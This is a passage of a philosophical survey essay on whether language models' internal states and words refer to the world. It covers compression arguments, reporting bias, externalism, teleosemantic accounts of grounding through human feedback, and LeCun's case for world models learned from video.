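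He proposes an experiment to decide between these explanations. In some cases the two patterns probably differ, since people are likely to mention Australia with Sydney more often than with Canberra. Researchers could adjust a model's vectors to fit either the real capitals or the word statistics more closely, and see which adjustment improves its predictions more. The closest study Williams found altered only the fit to real geography. Until someone makes the comparison, a match between a model's geometry and the world is evidence about the information the model has recovered, but it does not settle what the model's states refer to.

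### Why predicting text might require tracking the world

One general reason to expect a text predictor to pick up the structure of the world is that many sentences describe the same state of affairs. For example, sentences saying that one town is north of another all depend on the towns' latitudes. With 1,000 towns there are 499,500 pairs, and a model could store the right answer for each. It could also store the 1,000 latitudes and work out any answer by comparing two of them. The latitudes take far less space, and they give the right answer even for pairs that nobody has written about.

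Søgaard argues that models must do something like this because their memory is limited. Most can memorise only a small fraction of their training text, so they have to guess the rest, and good guessing requires a model of what the text describes. Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, similarly argue that training on prediction doesn't rule out representing the world, because representing the world can be a means of predicting text. For example, some grasp of physics helps a model predict the next word of a physics textbook.

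Piantadosi and Hill also compare learning from text to inference in science. Physicists can work out a theory of gravity from measurements of the moon's movement because gravity produced that movement. Similarly, human concepts produced human text. They cite Packard and colleagues, who showed in 1980 that a record of one changing quantity can sometimes reveal the shape of a system with several. For example, a record of a pendulum's position also reveals its speed, because speed is how fast the position changes. Text might likewise reveal more about the thoughts behind it than any single sentence contains. The analogy shows that intuition is a poor guide to what a learner could recover from text, but not how much text preserves.

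Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, tested a consequence of the compression argument. If true statements fit together and errors do not, a model should assign more probability to the truth even when both are equally common in its training text. If the errors follow a rule of their own, the model should assign equal probability to both. Krestnikov trained small models from scratch on 5,000 mathematical problems, each of which appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. He then measured the correct solution's share of the total probability assigned to it and to every wrong solution his error generator could have produced. A model that reproduced the frequencies in its training text would score 50%.

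When the errors were random, a model with 86 million parameters assigned 59% of the probability to the correct solutions. Smaller models showed no preference for them. When a single false rule produced all the errors for a type of problem, the correct solutions received between 43.5% and 48.8%. Krestnikov attributes the shortfall below 50% to the wrong solutions being slightly shorter. The models did not favour truth over a consistent falsehood in these conditions.

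The compression argument predicts this pattern, but a more direct test went against the argument. If compression were the cause, a model should resist a false rule more strongly when the rule takes more space to store. Krestnikov tested false rules with 1, 4, 16 and 64 constants. The correct shares were 55.6%, 51.9%, 52.6% and 51.3%, so they did not rise. The rule with one constant was consistent, and Krestnikov cannot fully explain why the model still favored the truth over it. He concludes that compression motivated the experiments but that they do not establish it as the mechanism.

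These models were tiny by current standards, so the results give little evidence of how much a large model recovers. The compression argument also does not show that the compact description is one coherent picture of the world. Millière and Buckner note that even Othello-GPT, a model trained on moves from the board game Othello, seems to track the board with many local and sometimes conflicting rules.

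### What people leave out and what they repeat

Text is a distorted record of the world because people seldom write down what their readers already know, a tendency researchers call reporting bias. *The World of an Octopus* (2021) relates it to the philosopher Paul Grice's maxim that speakers should give as much information as the conversation needs and no more. A shopper might mention that a banana is green, but people rarely have reason to call one yellow. The study compared people's judgements of objects' colours with the colours given for those objects in large collections of text. By all but one measure, text matched people's judgements less well for objects with a single typical colour than for objects that come in several.

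The same thing happens with events. *Event knowledge in large language models* (2022) explains that writers discuss unusual events at length and take ordinary ones for granted. Stories in which a girl eats an apple are common but brief, whereas a story in which she eats a lemon with its peel may give the event a paragraph. Impossible events almost never appear in text, so models correctly give them a low probability. Models have more difficulty telling likely events from unlikely ones.

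Larger models overcome some of this bias. Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues (2022), in *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?*, asked models for the typical colours of objects. Large models such as GPT-3 and PaLM did much better than smaller ones and came closer to human judgements, although they too had learned from text. A fact that people rarely state directly may still appear elsewhere in their writing. For example, they rarely write "yellow lemon", but they do write about lemon-yellow paint. Such indirect mentions cannot help with facts that almost never appear in writing, such as how much a lemon's skin gives when pressed. Liu and colleagues limit their conclusion to biases in how often words occur near each other.

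Errors that people repeat are a different problem, because the text contains plenty of information but the information is wrong. Krestnikov compares his consistent false rules with the results of TruthfulQA, a set of questions on which models reproduced common human misconceptions. Real misconceptions are usually less self-contained than his rules, because somebody has often published a correction and the mistaken claim may conflict with other things people write. A model can use those conflicts only if they are in the text.

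### Words with a history

The argument from causal history does not require a model to get anything right. Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, illustrate this with a text message. Luke has read only one sentence about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano, "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete", and he texts it to a friend. The sentence is false, because it was Kurt Gödel who proved incompleteness, but it is still about Peano, even though Luke knows nothing true about him. If ants happened to leave a trail spelling out the same sentence, they would not have said anything about anyone.

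Mandelkern and Linzen explain the difference by the word's history. Luke got the name from a writer, who got it from others, in a chain that leads back to Peano. The philosopher Saul Kripke made this theory of reference famous, and philosophers call it externalism because it places what fixes reference outside the speaker's mind. In *Making AI Intelligible*, Cappelen and Dever (2021) note that nobody could discover what "Paris" is about by examining only the person who says "John is in Paris". The words in a language model's training text, unlike the shapes in the ants' trail, already have histories of use. Mandelkern and Linzen argue that this may be enough for the model's own words to refer.

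In *Language Models and Externalism*, Ostertag (2025) replies that history alone cannot determine reference, even for people. Mandelkern and Linzen borrow an example from the philosopher Hilary Putnam, who imagined a planet just like Earth except that its rivers contain a different liquid, XYZ. "Water" refers to H2O on Earth and to XYZ there, and they attribute the difference to the liquid in each word's history. Ostertag asks why our word refers to H2O and not to oxygen, since every sample of water that people have named also contained oxygen, and the word's history therefore leads back to both. He doubts that the habits of experts could settle the matter, because chemists themselves use "water" for different substances in different contexts, and picking out the right uses seems to require the beliefs and abilities that the simple theory was meant to do without.

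This is a serious problem for a theory of how words get their reference in the first place, but less clearly a problem for models. People have somehow settled that "water" refers to H2O, and a model might only need to inherit the result. Whether it can depends on what inheriting a reference requires. Ostertag's other objection draws on Kripke's view that someone who picks up a name must intend to use it for the same thing as the person they got it from. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) also observes that Luke's ignorance does not matter, because a speaker can intend to refer to Peano while knowing nothing about him. Ostertag accepts that a model's words could refer if models have such intentions or if reference does not require them, but he doubts that either is true.

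Millière and Buckner report that several philosophers have tried to do without the intention. Koch argues that a model's design can take its place, since developers build models to continue the patterns of use in their training text. Pepp goes further and holds that mechanical repetition is enough to pass a reference on. Lederman and Mahowald treat models as a technology for transmitting text, rather like a library, and hold that the models' output has meaning because human writing did. They also point to a case that this does not explain, since a model can draw a picture out of typed characters and invent a name for part of the picture. The name has no earlier use, so its reference cannot have come from the training text.

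In *On the referential capacity of language models*, Baggio and Murphy accept the argument from history only for a narrow class of words, mainly proper names and terms for natural kinds such as "water" and "electron". "Democracy" has a history too, but that history does not lead back to an object that somebody once named. What "here", "now" and "I" refer to depends on who is speaking, where and when, and it is unclear what place a model's "here" could refer to.

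They also object that models process tokens, which need not have a history of their own. For example, one tokeniser splits "motionlessness" into "motion" and "lessness". This objection seems weaker, because a printer also sets words letter by letter and the printed words still refer to things.

Baggio and Murphy suggest that if a model writes a biography of Peano, the text can be *about* Peano, as the same text from a person would be, without the model referring to him. They want to avoid calling the model's output meaningless, because readers need to be able to say which parts are false. Their suggestion allows for this, but it leaves the model itself with no referential grounding.

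### How the arguments combine

Søgaard classifies the positions in this debate by four yes-or-no questions. Has a model learned the relations among words? Do its words refer because of its internal structure? Do they refer because of outside causes, such as the history of its training text? Or do outside causes make words refer only in chatbots trained on human feedback? The four questions allow 16 combinations of answers, but Søgaard notes that the last two can't both be answered yes, which leaves 12. He finds defenders for only five of these and adds a sixth position, which he prefers.

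| Position | Relations among words | Reference from internal structure | Reference from outside causes | Defenders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | No | No | Bender and Koller |
| 2 | Yes | No | No | Piantadosi and Hill; Baggio and Murphy |
| 3 | Yes | Yes | No | Lyre; Pavlick |
| 4 | Yes | No | Yes | Mandelkern and Linzen; Cappelen and Dever |
| 5 | Yes | No | Only for chatbots | Coelho Mollo and Millière |
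| 6 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Søgaard |

Some placements are rough. Piantadosi and Hill do not rule out reference, since they think having the right relations helps determine what a word refers to. Lyre is close to the sixth position because he appeals to the people who wrote the text as well as to structure.

Søgaard suspects that the first two positions barely differ. Models draw inferences they cannot have memorised, so it is hard to deny that they have learned relations among words, whether or not anyone calls this meaning. He adopts the position based on structure because of the evidence from matching vectors across languages and between text and images. He does not think history is enough for understanding, because a model that had learned only that capital letters often follow full stops would have the same causal connection to its training text as a much better one. Mandelkern and Linzen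 could reply that they were asking whether a model's words refer, not whether the model understands them.

Søgaard himself holds that structure fixes some concepts, such as colours, and history fixes others, such as proper names. This division makes sense because colours have an uneven pattern of similarities that a model can recover, whereas the name "Peano" could have belonged to anyone. But structure and history can conflict. If a model had learned mostly from people who make Luke's mistake, its internal state for "Peano" might fit Gödel better than Peano, and only the name's history would make it about Peano. Søgaard can appeal to history for a proper name. "Lemon" is harder, because the word has a long history of use and the fruit also has a distinctive place among colours, tastes and shapes. He does not say whether structure or history should take priority when they conflict.

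## The view that human feedback ties models to the world

Pre-training scores a model only on how well it predicts what people wrote. Some philosophers think human feedback also scores it on whether its answers are true, and that meeting this second standard ties the model's internal states to the world.

An early related view came from the philosopher Patrick Butlin, who argued in 2021 that what a machine can represent depends on what the machine is for. *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* (Grindrod, 2024) explains that Butlin doubted a pure text predictor's output could be meaningful, because its task concerns only how probable some words are given others. A chatbot can have a different kind of task. If a clinic uses one to decide which patients need a doctor, the chatbot has to keep track of whether a patient has a rash. Its success then depends on the actual condition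 of the patient's skin, even though it receives only typed messages.

The chatbot has never seen skin, so Butlin also had to explain how it could share the human concept of a rash. He appealed to the way people borrow concepts from each other. Someone who knows almost nothing about viruses can still think about viruses, because they use the word as others do and accept correction from experts. In the same way, a chatbot that called a smudge of marker pen a tattoo could change how it used the word after the patient corrected it. Søgaard objects that a base model does this too, if authors count as experts, because pre-training adjusts the model when its use of a word differs from theirs.

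Grindrod notes that Butlin has since modified his position. Butlin's 2021 argument relied more on a chatbot's purpose than on feedback, since a clinic could give a chatbot that purpose without anyone rating its answers. Coelho Mollo and Millière look for the connection between models and the world in the training itself.

### The argument from post-training

Coelho Mollo and Millière published the final version of *The Vector Grounding Problem* in February 2026. Their argument about feedback runs roughly as follows:

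1. An internal state is about some feature of the world if it carries information about that feature, and evolution, learning or training selected it for carrying that information.
2. A language model's states carry information about the world, because the people who wrote its training text were dealing with the world.
3. Next-token prediction sets only a linguistic standard of success, which is whether the prediction matches the text.
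4. Rating answers for factual accuracy sets a standard that depends on the facts.
5. Training on those ratings strengthens some internal states because the information they carry helps the model give accurate answers.
6. Those states are therefore about the world, and so are the answers they help to produce.

The opening premise comes from teleosemantics, a family of theories that explain what a state is about by what it is for. A theory of representation has to explain what makes a representation wrong, and information alone cannot explain this. Smoke carries information about fire because fire causes smoke, but smoke cannot misrepresent anything.

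Teleosemantics explains error through function. The heart's function is to pump blood because pumping blood kept past animals with hearts alive, and a heart that stops pumping fails to perform that function. Some neurons in the visual cortex likewise have the function of detecting edges. When an optical illusion makes them fire where there is no edge, they misrepresent the scene. The rest of the system must also use the information, as the brain does when it guides a hand towards an edge.

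The second premise allows the links between a model and the world to be indirect. Coelho Mollo and Millière point out that most people have never been near enriched uranium and can think about it only because others have told them of it. They also argue that the patterns of language are less arbitrary than linguists have often assumed. "I came, I saw, I conquered" gives the events in the order they happened, and across a large body of text such regularities preserve much of the world's structure.

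It is easy to find information in a model, but hard to show that training selected any of the model's states for carrying it. Coelho Mollo and Millière distinguish the model's immediate task, predicting tokens, from what it may achieve by doing so, such as describing something correctly. A state has a world-involving function if training selected it for a job whose success depends on how the world is. They think pre-training can produce such functions in limited domains, such as board games, but that fine-tuning is the most straightforward case.

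### Training on truthfulness alone

Their example is a model that can follow instructions but has had no training for accuracy. Judges compare pairs of its answers and choose solely by which contains more truth and fewer falsehoods. The developers then train the model on these judged pairs using direct preference optimization, which does not require a separate reward model.

Suppose one question is whether a lemon floats in water. Lemons generally do, so the judge prefers answer A, "It floats", to answer B, "It sinks". The loss for this pair is

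loss = −log sigmoid( β · [ log( p_new(A) / p_start(A) ) − log( p_new(B) / p_start(B) ) ] )

As in the RLHF formula, p_start and p_new are the starting and current probabilities of an answer, and β is a constant. Suppose the model initially gives A a probability of 0.2 and B 0.3. Before any update, p_new equals p_start, so both logarithms are zero and the loss is 0.69. If training raises A to 0.3 and lowers B to 0.2, and β is 0.5, the loss falls to 0.51.

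This formula does not refer to lemons, and developers who wanted politer answers would use the same one. Facts about lemons affect training through the judge's choice. If lemons sank, a competent judge would have chosen B, and training would have pushed the model toward B instead. In pre-training, by contrast, predictions are scored only against the text.

A model that has been through this training will still make mistakes, and might claim that limes float, although they usually sink. Coelho Mollo and Millière think its states can still be about limes, because a state's function depends on what training selected it to do, not on how often it succeeds. Neurons that detect edges keep that function even when an illusion makes them respond to an edge that isn't there. On this theory, the model's claim about limes counts as a failure only if some state has the function of representing limes correctly.

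They limit the conclusion to domains where the judges paid attention to accuracy. They add that other aims of post-training also depend on the world. Advice about removing a stain, for example, is helpful only if the stain comes out.

The argument is weakest where it moves from ratings to particular internal states. Training on the question about lemons could strengthen a state that carries information about lemons. It could also strengthen a general tendency to write like an encyclopaedia, if answers in that style were usually true. In that case, the model's states for lemons might have no new function. The example shows how feedback could select a state for its information about the world, but only experiments on what tuning changes inside a model could show that it does.

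The account may also apply to very simple machines. A reader of Coelho Mollo and Millière's blog post objected that engineers tune industrial controllers until their internal states guide successful behaviour, so a controller seems to qualify too. Coelho Mollo and Millière could accept this, since they claim only that a model's states are about things, not that the model understands them.

### Why images and robot bodies are not required

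If the argument works, a text-only model can have referential grounding without images or a body. Coelho Mollo and Millière also argue that images and a body are not enough for grounding, because they do not by themselves provide the right history of selection.

One of Coelho Mollo and Millière's examples is CLIP, a model that learned to match photographs with captions. Training made the vector for a picture of a lemon similar to the vector for its caption and unlike the vectors for other captions. Connecting words to pictures in this way gives them a limited kind of sensorimotor grounding. But Coelho Mollo and Millière see no standard of success beyond the matching task, so they doubt that CLIP's states are about lemons. Other developers attach an image encoder to a language model without changing the language model's parameters. Any referential grounding in such a system comes from the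 language model.

Coelho Mollo and Millière apply the same reasoning to robots. In a system called SayCan, a language model breaks an instruction into simple actions, which a separate controller carries out. Developers don't retrain the language model when the robot drops something, so in their view the robot's body does nothing to connect the model's words to the world. In RT-2, by contrast, developers trained the model itself to turn images and instructions into actions that achieve physical goals. Coelho Mollo and Millière think this kind of training can give the model's internal states new functions, because success depends on what happens to real objects.

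Coelho Mollo and Millière's doubt about CLIP is hard to reconcile with their argument about feedback. People usually write "a lemon" under a photograph because it shows a lemon, just as judges choose "It floats" because lemons float. In both cases the training signal comes from a person's choice of words, which the facts help to explain. The judges had instructions to aim at the truth, but people who write captions generally aim at it too. Coelho Mollo and Millière could accept that CLIP's states are about things and still use SayCan to show that having a body is not enough to make a system's states about things.

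### The facts or the raters' beliefs

*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?*, from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, applies the same theory of representation but reaches a different conclusion. It argues that the states of a pre-trained model represent statistics about which words occur together, and that fine-tuning redirects them towards human beliefs, which people express in text and in their judgements of a model's output.

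This objection is serious, as an example shows. Suppose the judges wrongly assume that limes float because lemons do. They will prefer "It floats" for both fruits, so training will favour the false answer about limes. A state that carries information about the judges' beliefs will lead to reward for both fruits, while a state that carries information about the fruits themselves will lead to reward only for lemons. If training selects states for whatever earns reward, it seems to select them for tracking the judges' beliefs.

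The best reply is that it matters why the judges believe what they do. If they put each fruit in a bowl of water before choosing, their beliefs connect the fruit to the reward. Light similarly connects an edge to the neurons that detect it, and the neurons still represent the edge. If the judges just choose whatever sounds right, their choices depend much less on the fruit. What feedback selects for would then depend on how the raters work, and the same algorithm could lead one model's states to represent the facts and another's to represent popular opinion.

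This reply does not settle cases where careful judges are still mistaken. Søgaard notes that an artefact's function is usually what its designers made it for, whereas an animal's traits get their functions from past selection, and that both ideas could apply to a language model. If developers ask for accurate answers, "limes float" is an error judged by what they intended, but a success judged by selection alone, because training rewarded it. Coelho Mollo and Millière rely on selection, so they cannot simply appeal to what the developers wanted.

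Coelho Mollo and Millière treat theories of representation as scientific explanations, so they regard traditional worries about exactly which content a state has as misguided. But the difference between facts and beliefs matters for explanation too, since a model that follows the judges' beliefs about limes will be wrong where the judges are wrong. In their 2026 blog post, Coelho Mollo and Millière allow that a model's states may represent things that do not match human concepts. A state might represent something between the facts and the judges' beliefs, such as what people who have looked into a question tend to accept.

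The same objection would apply to much of what people learn from each other. If a child's parents think whales are fish, they will approve when she calls a whale a fish, yet her word "whale" refers to whales, not her parents' opinions. Few adults have tested what they learned at school about uranium. If being rewarded for matching someone's belief meant that a thought was about that belief, their thoughts about uranium would be about their teachers' beliefs. People do check some of what others tell them, but they can think about uranium without having checked anything about it.

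*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* also argues that a system can have some competence about the world, including understanding, without having states directed at the world. On this view, a model might understand a question about limes even if feedback had directed its states at people's beliefs. This argument makes the dispute less important for judging what models can do.

Arai and Tsugawa (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?*, do not require a connection to the world. They follow the philosopher Robert Brandom, who explains a sentence's meaning by its place in the inferences that a community of speakers treats as correct. For example, someone who calls a fruit a lemon has to accept that it is a citrus fruit. They describe truth in a language model as relative to its training data and propose a consensus theory of truth for models, in which RLHF supplies some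 of the norms. On such a theory, a model's only access to truth is through what its trainers and raters accept.

But a consensus can be wrong. If everyone agreed that limes float, putting one in a bowl of water would be enough to change their minds, and raters who had seen it sink would start choosing different answers. The reward would still come directly from agreement among raters, but the test would have changed what they agreed on.

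Coelho Mollo and Millière also distinguish how a model's states come to refer from whether they refer. The states depend on people for their connection to the world without being about people, just as an astronomer's knowledge of a distant galaxy depends on a telescope without being about the telescope. Arai and Tsugawa's view draws on Brandom's theory, which concerns human language, so it is not really an objection to models in particular. Anyone who concludes from it that a model's words do not refer to the world has to explain why the same conclusion does not follow for people, whether or not they learn by testimony.

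### Two identical models

Søgaard objects that if reference depends on feedback, two models could be identical and yet only one of them refer to anything. Suppose a base model, A, is already so good at dialogue that fine-tuning leaves all its parameters unchanged. Call the fine-tuned model B. If only chatbots have referential grounding, B's words refer to things and A's do not. Suppose people then upload both models to a website, and others make and share further copies. Søgaard finds it absurd that some of these identical files would refer to the world while others would not.

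Coelho Mollo and Millière accept a similar conclusion. They imagine a "Swamp LLM", an untrained model whose random starting parameters happen to match those of a fully trained one. They deny that its states are about anything, because no training selected them and so nothing makes its outputs correct or incorrect. They add that even a little further training would start to give the Swamp LLM functions. In another case, pre-training alone happens to give one model the same parameters that a second model reached through pre-training and feedback. They think the first model has whatever reference pre-training can provide, but lacks the reference that feedback gave the second.

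They could also question whether tuning selected anything in Søgaard's example, since it changed nothing. If it didn't, B would have no more reference than A. Standard methods would rarely produce such a case anyway, because the loss in the formula above starts at 0.69 however good the model already is. Training therefore favours the preferred answer even if the model was already likely to give it.

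Søgaard anticipates the reply that tuning counts only if it has enough influence. He argues that a difference at the hundredth decimal place of one parameter could then determine whether a model refers. But functions can develop gradually. Eyes did not acquire the function of seeing in a single generation, and a model's states need not acquire a function through one tiny adjustment to a parameter.

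Søgaard also imagines two companies that tune copies of the same model, one to make it non-sexist and the other to make it socialist, and happen to end up with identical models. It would be strange if the same sentence meant different things depending on which model produced it. But Søgaard thinks that history fixes what proper names refer to, so he must allow that identical models with different histories could refer to different people by "Peano". His objection works best against the claim that feedback is the only history that counts.

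Making reference depend on history at all has a drawback, which is that two identical models can then differ in what their states refer to without differing in behavior. Coelho Mollo and Millière write in their blog post that a good theory of representation for neural networks should help to predict what happens when researchers intervene on a model's states. Identical models respond identically to every intervention, so a difference in reference between them can't help with that prediction. It affects only why the states are there and what counts as an error. No probe could detect the difference either, because a probe measures a model's activity, not its history.

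This objection applies to every theory that makes reference depend on history, including theories of human thought, and not just to those that rely on testimony. Philosophers have long discussed "swampman", an exact copy of a person that forms by chance when lightning strikes a swamp. Those who think that human thoughts get their content from history usually deny that swampman has thoughts with any content.

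### Asking about words instead of internal states

Grindrod thinks it would be odd if a marginal procedure like fine-tuning determined whether a model's words refer to anything. Pre-training produces most of what makes language models impressive. Without any fine-tuning, GPT-3 outperformed earlier fine-tuned models on a range of language tasks.

Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that the quality of a system's output is a separate question from whether its states are about anything. Many simple animals have states that are about things, and a system could produce impressive output without having any such states. This is a good reply. The claim that fine-tuning is marginal has also weakened since 2024. In 2026, they describe fine-tuning as increasingly central to what models can do.

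Grindrod proposes that we stop applying theories of mental states and ask instead whether models use words meaningfully. He agrees that pre-training does not plausibly give a model the kind of function that mental reference requires. A model could learn to predict an elaborate artificial language just as well if none of the language's expressions referred to anything. But the meaning of people's words depends on a language that already exists, and he thinks a model can rely on the same language.

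The philosopher Gareth Evans distinguished producers of a name, who can recognise the thing it names and add information about it, from consumers, who use the name by drawing on that information. People who met Aristotle were producers, and everyone who uses the name today is a consumer. Grindrod argues that a language model is also a consumer, because it has stored the information people associate with names and can use it flexibly, but unlike a person, it is never a producer of any name.

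His other source is the philosopher Ruth Millikan, who holds that words survive because they do something useful for both speakers and hearers. People keep saying "lemon", for example, partly because saying it gets them lemons. A new use of the word is meaningful if this function helps to explain why that use occurred. Ants that trace the word by accident fail this condition. A very simple program that chooses each word from the one before it probably fails too, because it captures too little of why people use words. Grindrod thinks large models meet the condition, since pre-training makes them sensitive to the reasons a word appears where it does, although he grants that the explanation works differently for people.

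On either approach, a base model could use words meaningfully before receiving any feedback. Its sentence about Aristotle could be meaningful even if nothing inside the model referred to him. This would not solve the vector grounding problem, which concerns internal states.

Evans thought that a speaker must intend to take part in a particular naming practice. Grindrod drops this requirement, which makes it harder to explain what determines whether "Castro" refers to the Cuban leader or to a dog named after him. Grindrod suggests that what is said later in the conversation could determine this. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* argues instead that literal meaning requires intentions that models cannot plausibly have. Of all the proposals here, Grindrod's fits most easily with human learning by testimony, because it treats a model much like someone who has read about Aristotle.

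### Contact with things that matter

Cojocariu compares language models with the animals that made teleosemantics persuasive. A frog whose nerve cells respond to shadows as if they were flies will go hungry. The frog is in contact with flies, and its own survival depends on recognizing them. A language model learns from text, and its training rewards language that people find acceptable. When raters judge accuracy, they rely on their own experience of the world, but only a number reaches the model. Cojocariu concludes that the model borrows its connection to the world from the raters. He thinks grounding belongs to organisms and comes from encounters that matter to them, such as a cat's with a mouse, and that language builds on this later.

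It is not a problem in itself that someone else sets the standard for a correct response. Explosives do not matter to a sniffer dog, and a handler who knows where the sample is decides when the dog gets a treat, yet when the dog sits down beside a suitcase, its response is about explosives. But the dog can smell explosives, whereas a text-only model never encounters a lemon. The example therefore answers the objection that the standard comes from someone else, but not the objection that the model lacks contact with the world.

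Cojocariu explains what contact adds by distinguishing a state's remote causes from what the state responds to now. If the fly goes away, the frog's cells stop firing. Lemons are among the remote causes of a model's states, but taking a lemon away changes nothing in the model. He compares the model to a map drawn from other maps by someone who has never visited the place. The comparison also helps the other side, because a copied map of Paris is still a map of Paris and can get a visitor to the right station.

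Cojocariu also imagines settlers who take a language model from Earth to Mars. As they get used to lower gravity and having no breathable air outside, they start to use words such as "heavy" and "outside" differently. The model keeps suggesting that they step outside for fresh air. He thinks its associations would begin to shift only when the settlers' own writing entered its training text. But the settlers could also give the advice about fresh air low ratings, and training on those ratings would make it less likely even if nobody had written about the Martian atmosphere. Feedback can therefore correct a model about a change that its training text does not record, if raters notice the change.

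If every concept required contact, Cojocariu's objection would rule out most people's thoughts about Aristotle and uranium. He can avoid this by requiring contact only at the start of learning. A chemistry student who has never seen uranium has handled other metals and felt their weight, and can use these experiences to understand what a teacher says. This resembles Harnad's view that people learn new words from words they have already grounded, but Cojocariu adds that the early encounters must matter to the learner.

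Coelho Mollo and Millière compare text-only models to people who learn from testimony. The comparison shows that people can refer to particular things they have never encountered, such as uranium they have only heard about from a teacher. But those people have all had direct experience of other things, and a text-only model has had none, so the comparison does not show that a learner could get all of its reference from testimony. Coelho Mollo and Millière acknowledge that the model's complete dependence on other people's contact with the world is a substantial difference from animals.

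## The view that a learner needs experience of its own

Some AI researchers think text-only models fall short of human intelligence because they depend entirely on other people's experience. These researchers care less about what a model's words refer to than about what it can learn. Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who left Meta in 2025 to found the company AMI Labs, thinks text is the wrong kind of data. Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, and David Silver, who led DeepMind's work on the Go program AlphaGo, object instead to learning by imitation, because an imitator never acts and finds out what happens.

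The imaginary sensorigraph, which records everything people see, hear and feel, shows how LeCun's position differs from Sutton's. A network trained on millions of recorded lives would have most of the data that LeCun asks for. But it would still be learning from what people did, so Sutton's complaint about text would also apply to it.

### A four-year-old and the whole internet

LeCun's best-known argument is a calculation, which he repeated in an interview clip that circulated in November 2026. According to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练AI永远无法达到人类水平智能* (2026), he said that a typical large language model trains on about 20 trillion tokens, and that 20 to 30 trillion is almost all the text publicly available online. Each token takes about three bytes to store. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the optic nerve carries about two megabytes a second. LeCun puts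 both totals at roughly 100 terabytes:

text: 20 to 30 trillion tokens × 3 bytes = 60 to 90 terabytes

vision: 16,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 2 megabytes = 115 terabytes

The rounding is fair. The child is ahead by a factor of 1.3 to 1.9, and 16,000 hours works out to 11 waking hours a day. The report's estimate that a person would need several thousand years to read all this text is far too low. At 250 words a minute, without sleep, reading 20 trillion words would take about 150,000 years.

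LeCun concludes that training on text alone will never produce human-level AI. But the largest language models train on nearly as much data as a four-year-old has taken in through sight, so if quantity were what mattered, they should already be about as capable as the child. His conclusion also depends on the claim that a byte of vision teaches more about the world than a byte of text, which there are good reasons to doubt.

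By his count, an hour spent looking at a bedroom ceiling delivers 7.2 gigabytes, as much as 2.4 billion tokens, or some 24,000 long books. But the second minute adds almost nothing new to the first, whereas text comes from people who have already picked out what seemed worth saying. Someone who has seen many glasses fall can write that they usually break on tiles and often survive on carpet, which may sum up years of watching in fewer than 100 bytes. Because of this selection, bytes are a poor measure of what a learner receives from sight or text, though the selection has the drawback that people leave out what their readers already know.

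The number of bytes a learner receives is an even worse measure of what it keeps. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in his interview *Andrej Karpathy*, estimates that one version of Llama 3 stores about 0.07 bits in its parameters for each token of training text. LeCun counts three bytes, or 24 bits, per token, so on these figures the model retains about 1/340 of the text. LeCun's calculation doesn't include an estimate of how much the child retains.

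Redundant data can still help a learner, though. A learner can predict one moment from the last only because the two have a lot in common, and a child may learn how balls roll from many views of the same rolling ball. Children who are blind from birth are a bigger problem for the calculation, because they receive little or nothing through the optic nerve and still reach human intelligence. LeCun could reply that they learn by touch, hearing and movement, but then the figure of two megabytes a second would no longer support his conclusion.

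### Why video is harder to predict than text

LeCun has a better argument, about the kind of signal rather than the amount. In *Learning Abstractions*, a published conversation (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), he says he spent at least ten years trying to make machines learn by predicting video and was surprised when a simple form of prediction worked so well for text. He says it worked because a language has a finite number of words, so a model can give each possible next word a probability.

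Nothing similar is possible for whole images. Even a picture of 100 by 100 dots, each black or white, can take 2^10,000 forms, a number with more than 3,000 digits. The number of possible paragraphs is also astronomical, but language models handle this by predicting one token at a time. Researchers have tried the same approach with video, cutting the frames into small squares and treating each square like a word. LeCun says this doesn't work very well, because so much of what happens in a video depends on details that the earlier frames don't contain.

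Suppose someone drops a lemon into a bowl of water. Anyone can predict that it will go under, come up and float, but nobody can predict every ripple and glint of light. A model that has to predict each pixel is penalised for missing the ripples as well as the lemon. LeCun's alternative is the joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. An encoder turns the scene before (x) and the scene after (y) into descriptions that leave out some of the detail, and a predictor tries to get from the first description to the second. If a is the action taken, training reduces

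error = distance between Predict(Encode(x), a) and Encode(y)

An encoder that keeps the lemon's position and drops the ripples can make this error small. An encoder that gives every scene the same description makes the error zero, but the system learns nothing. LeCun calls this collapse and regards preventing it as the main difficulty. When the method works, he thinks it resembles science. The ideal gas law, for example, predicts the pressure of a gas from its temperature and volume while ignoring the position and speed of every molecule.

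This argument weakens his own calculation, because if a good learner throws away most of the detail that reaches the eye, 115 terabytes is a poor measure of how much a child has learned. It also partly supports learning from text, since the sentence "the lemon floats" already leaves out the ripples. But text tends to leave out how tightly to hold a wet lemon, which a robot would need to know.

LeCun wants to use such predictions to build what he calls a world model, a system that predicts the next state of the world from its current state and an imagined action. A machine with a world model could predict the results of several actions before acting and choose the one with the best result. Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026) reports that he called current systems "completely helpless" in the physical world and said that almost none of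 the agents now popular can predict the outcome of their actions.

A learner could get much of a world model by watching. LeCun's example is astronomy, in which people learned to predict the movements of planets they could not influence. According to *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026), he argued in July 2026 that a child learns more about the world by looking around than even the largest chatbot learns from everything written on the internet. But he thinks experiments help too. Babies of about eight months will throw one toy after another from a high chair and watch each one fall, and a helium balloon fascinates them because it doesn't fall.

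IT之家's *“AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026) reports that LeCun, speaking in Seoul in October, granted that language models are very good at programming and mathematics, where he thinks the sequences are predictable. New theorems from a language model are therefore not evidence against his view. He also said that no robot can yet do a task without any training for it and no car can drive itself everywhere, though a teenager can learn to drive with a few hours' practice. His point is that the teenager has already spent many years looking and moving before those few hours.

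He also argues that making a language model larger does not fix the problem. Cadot (2026), in *Yann LeCun tient peut-être la preuve*, reports on a study that LeCun and Randall Balestriero posted in October 2026, in which a small model with better data formed a better picture of the world than a language model 660 times its size.

### The 2022 essay on language

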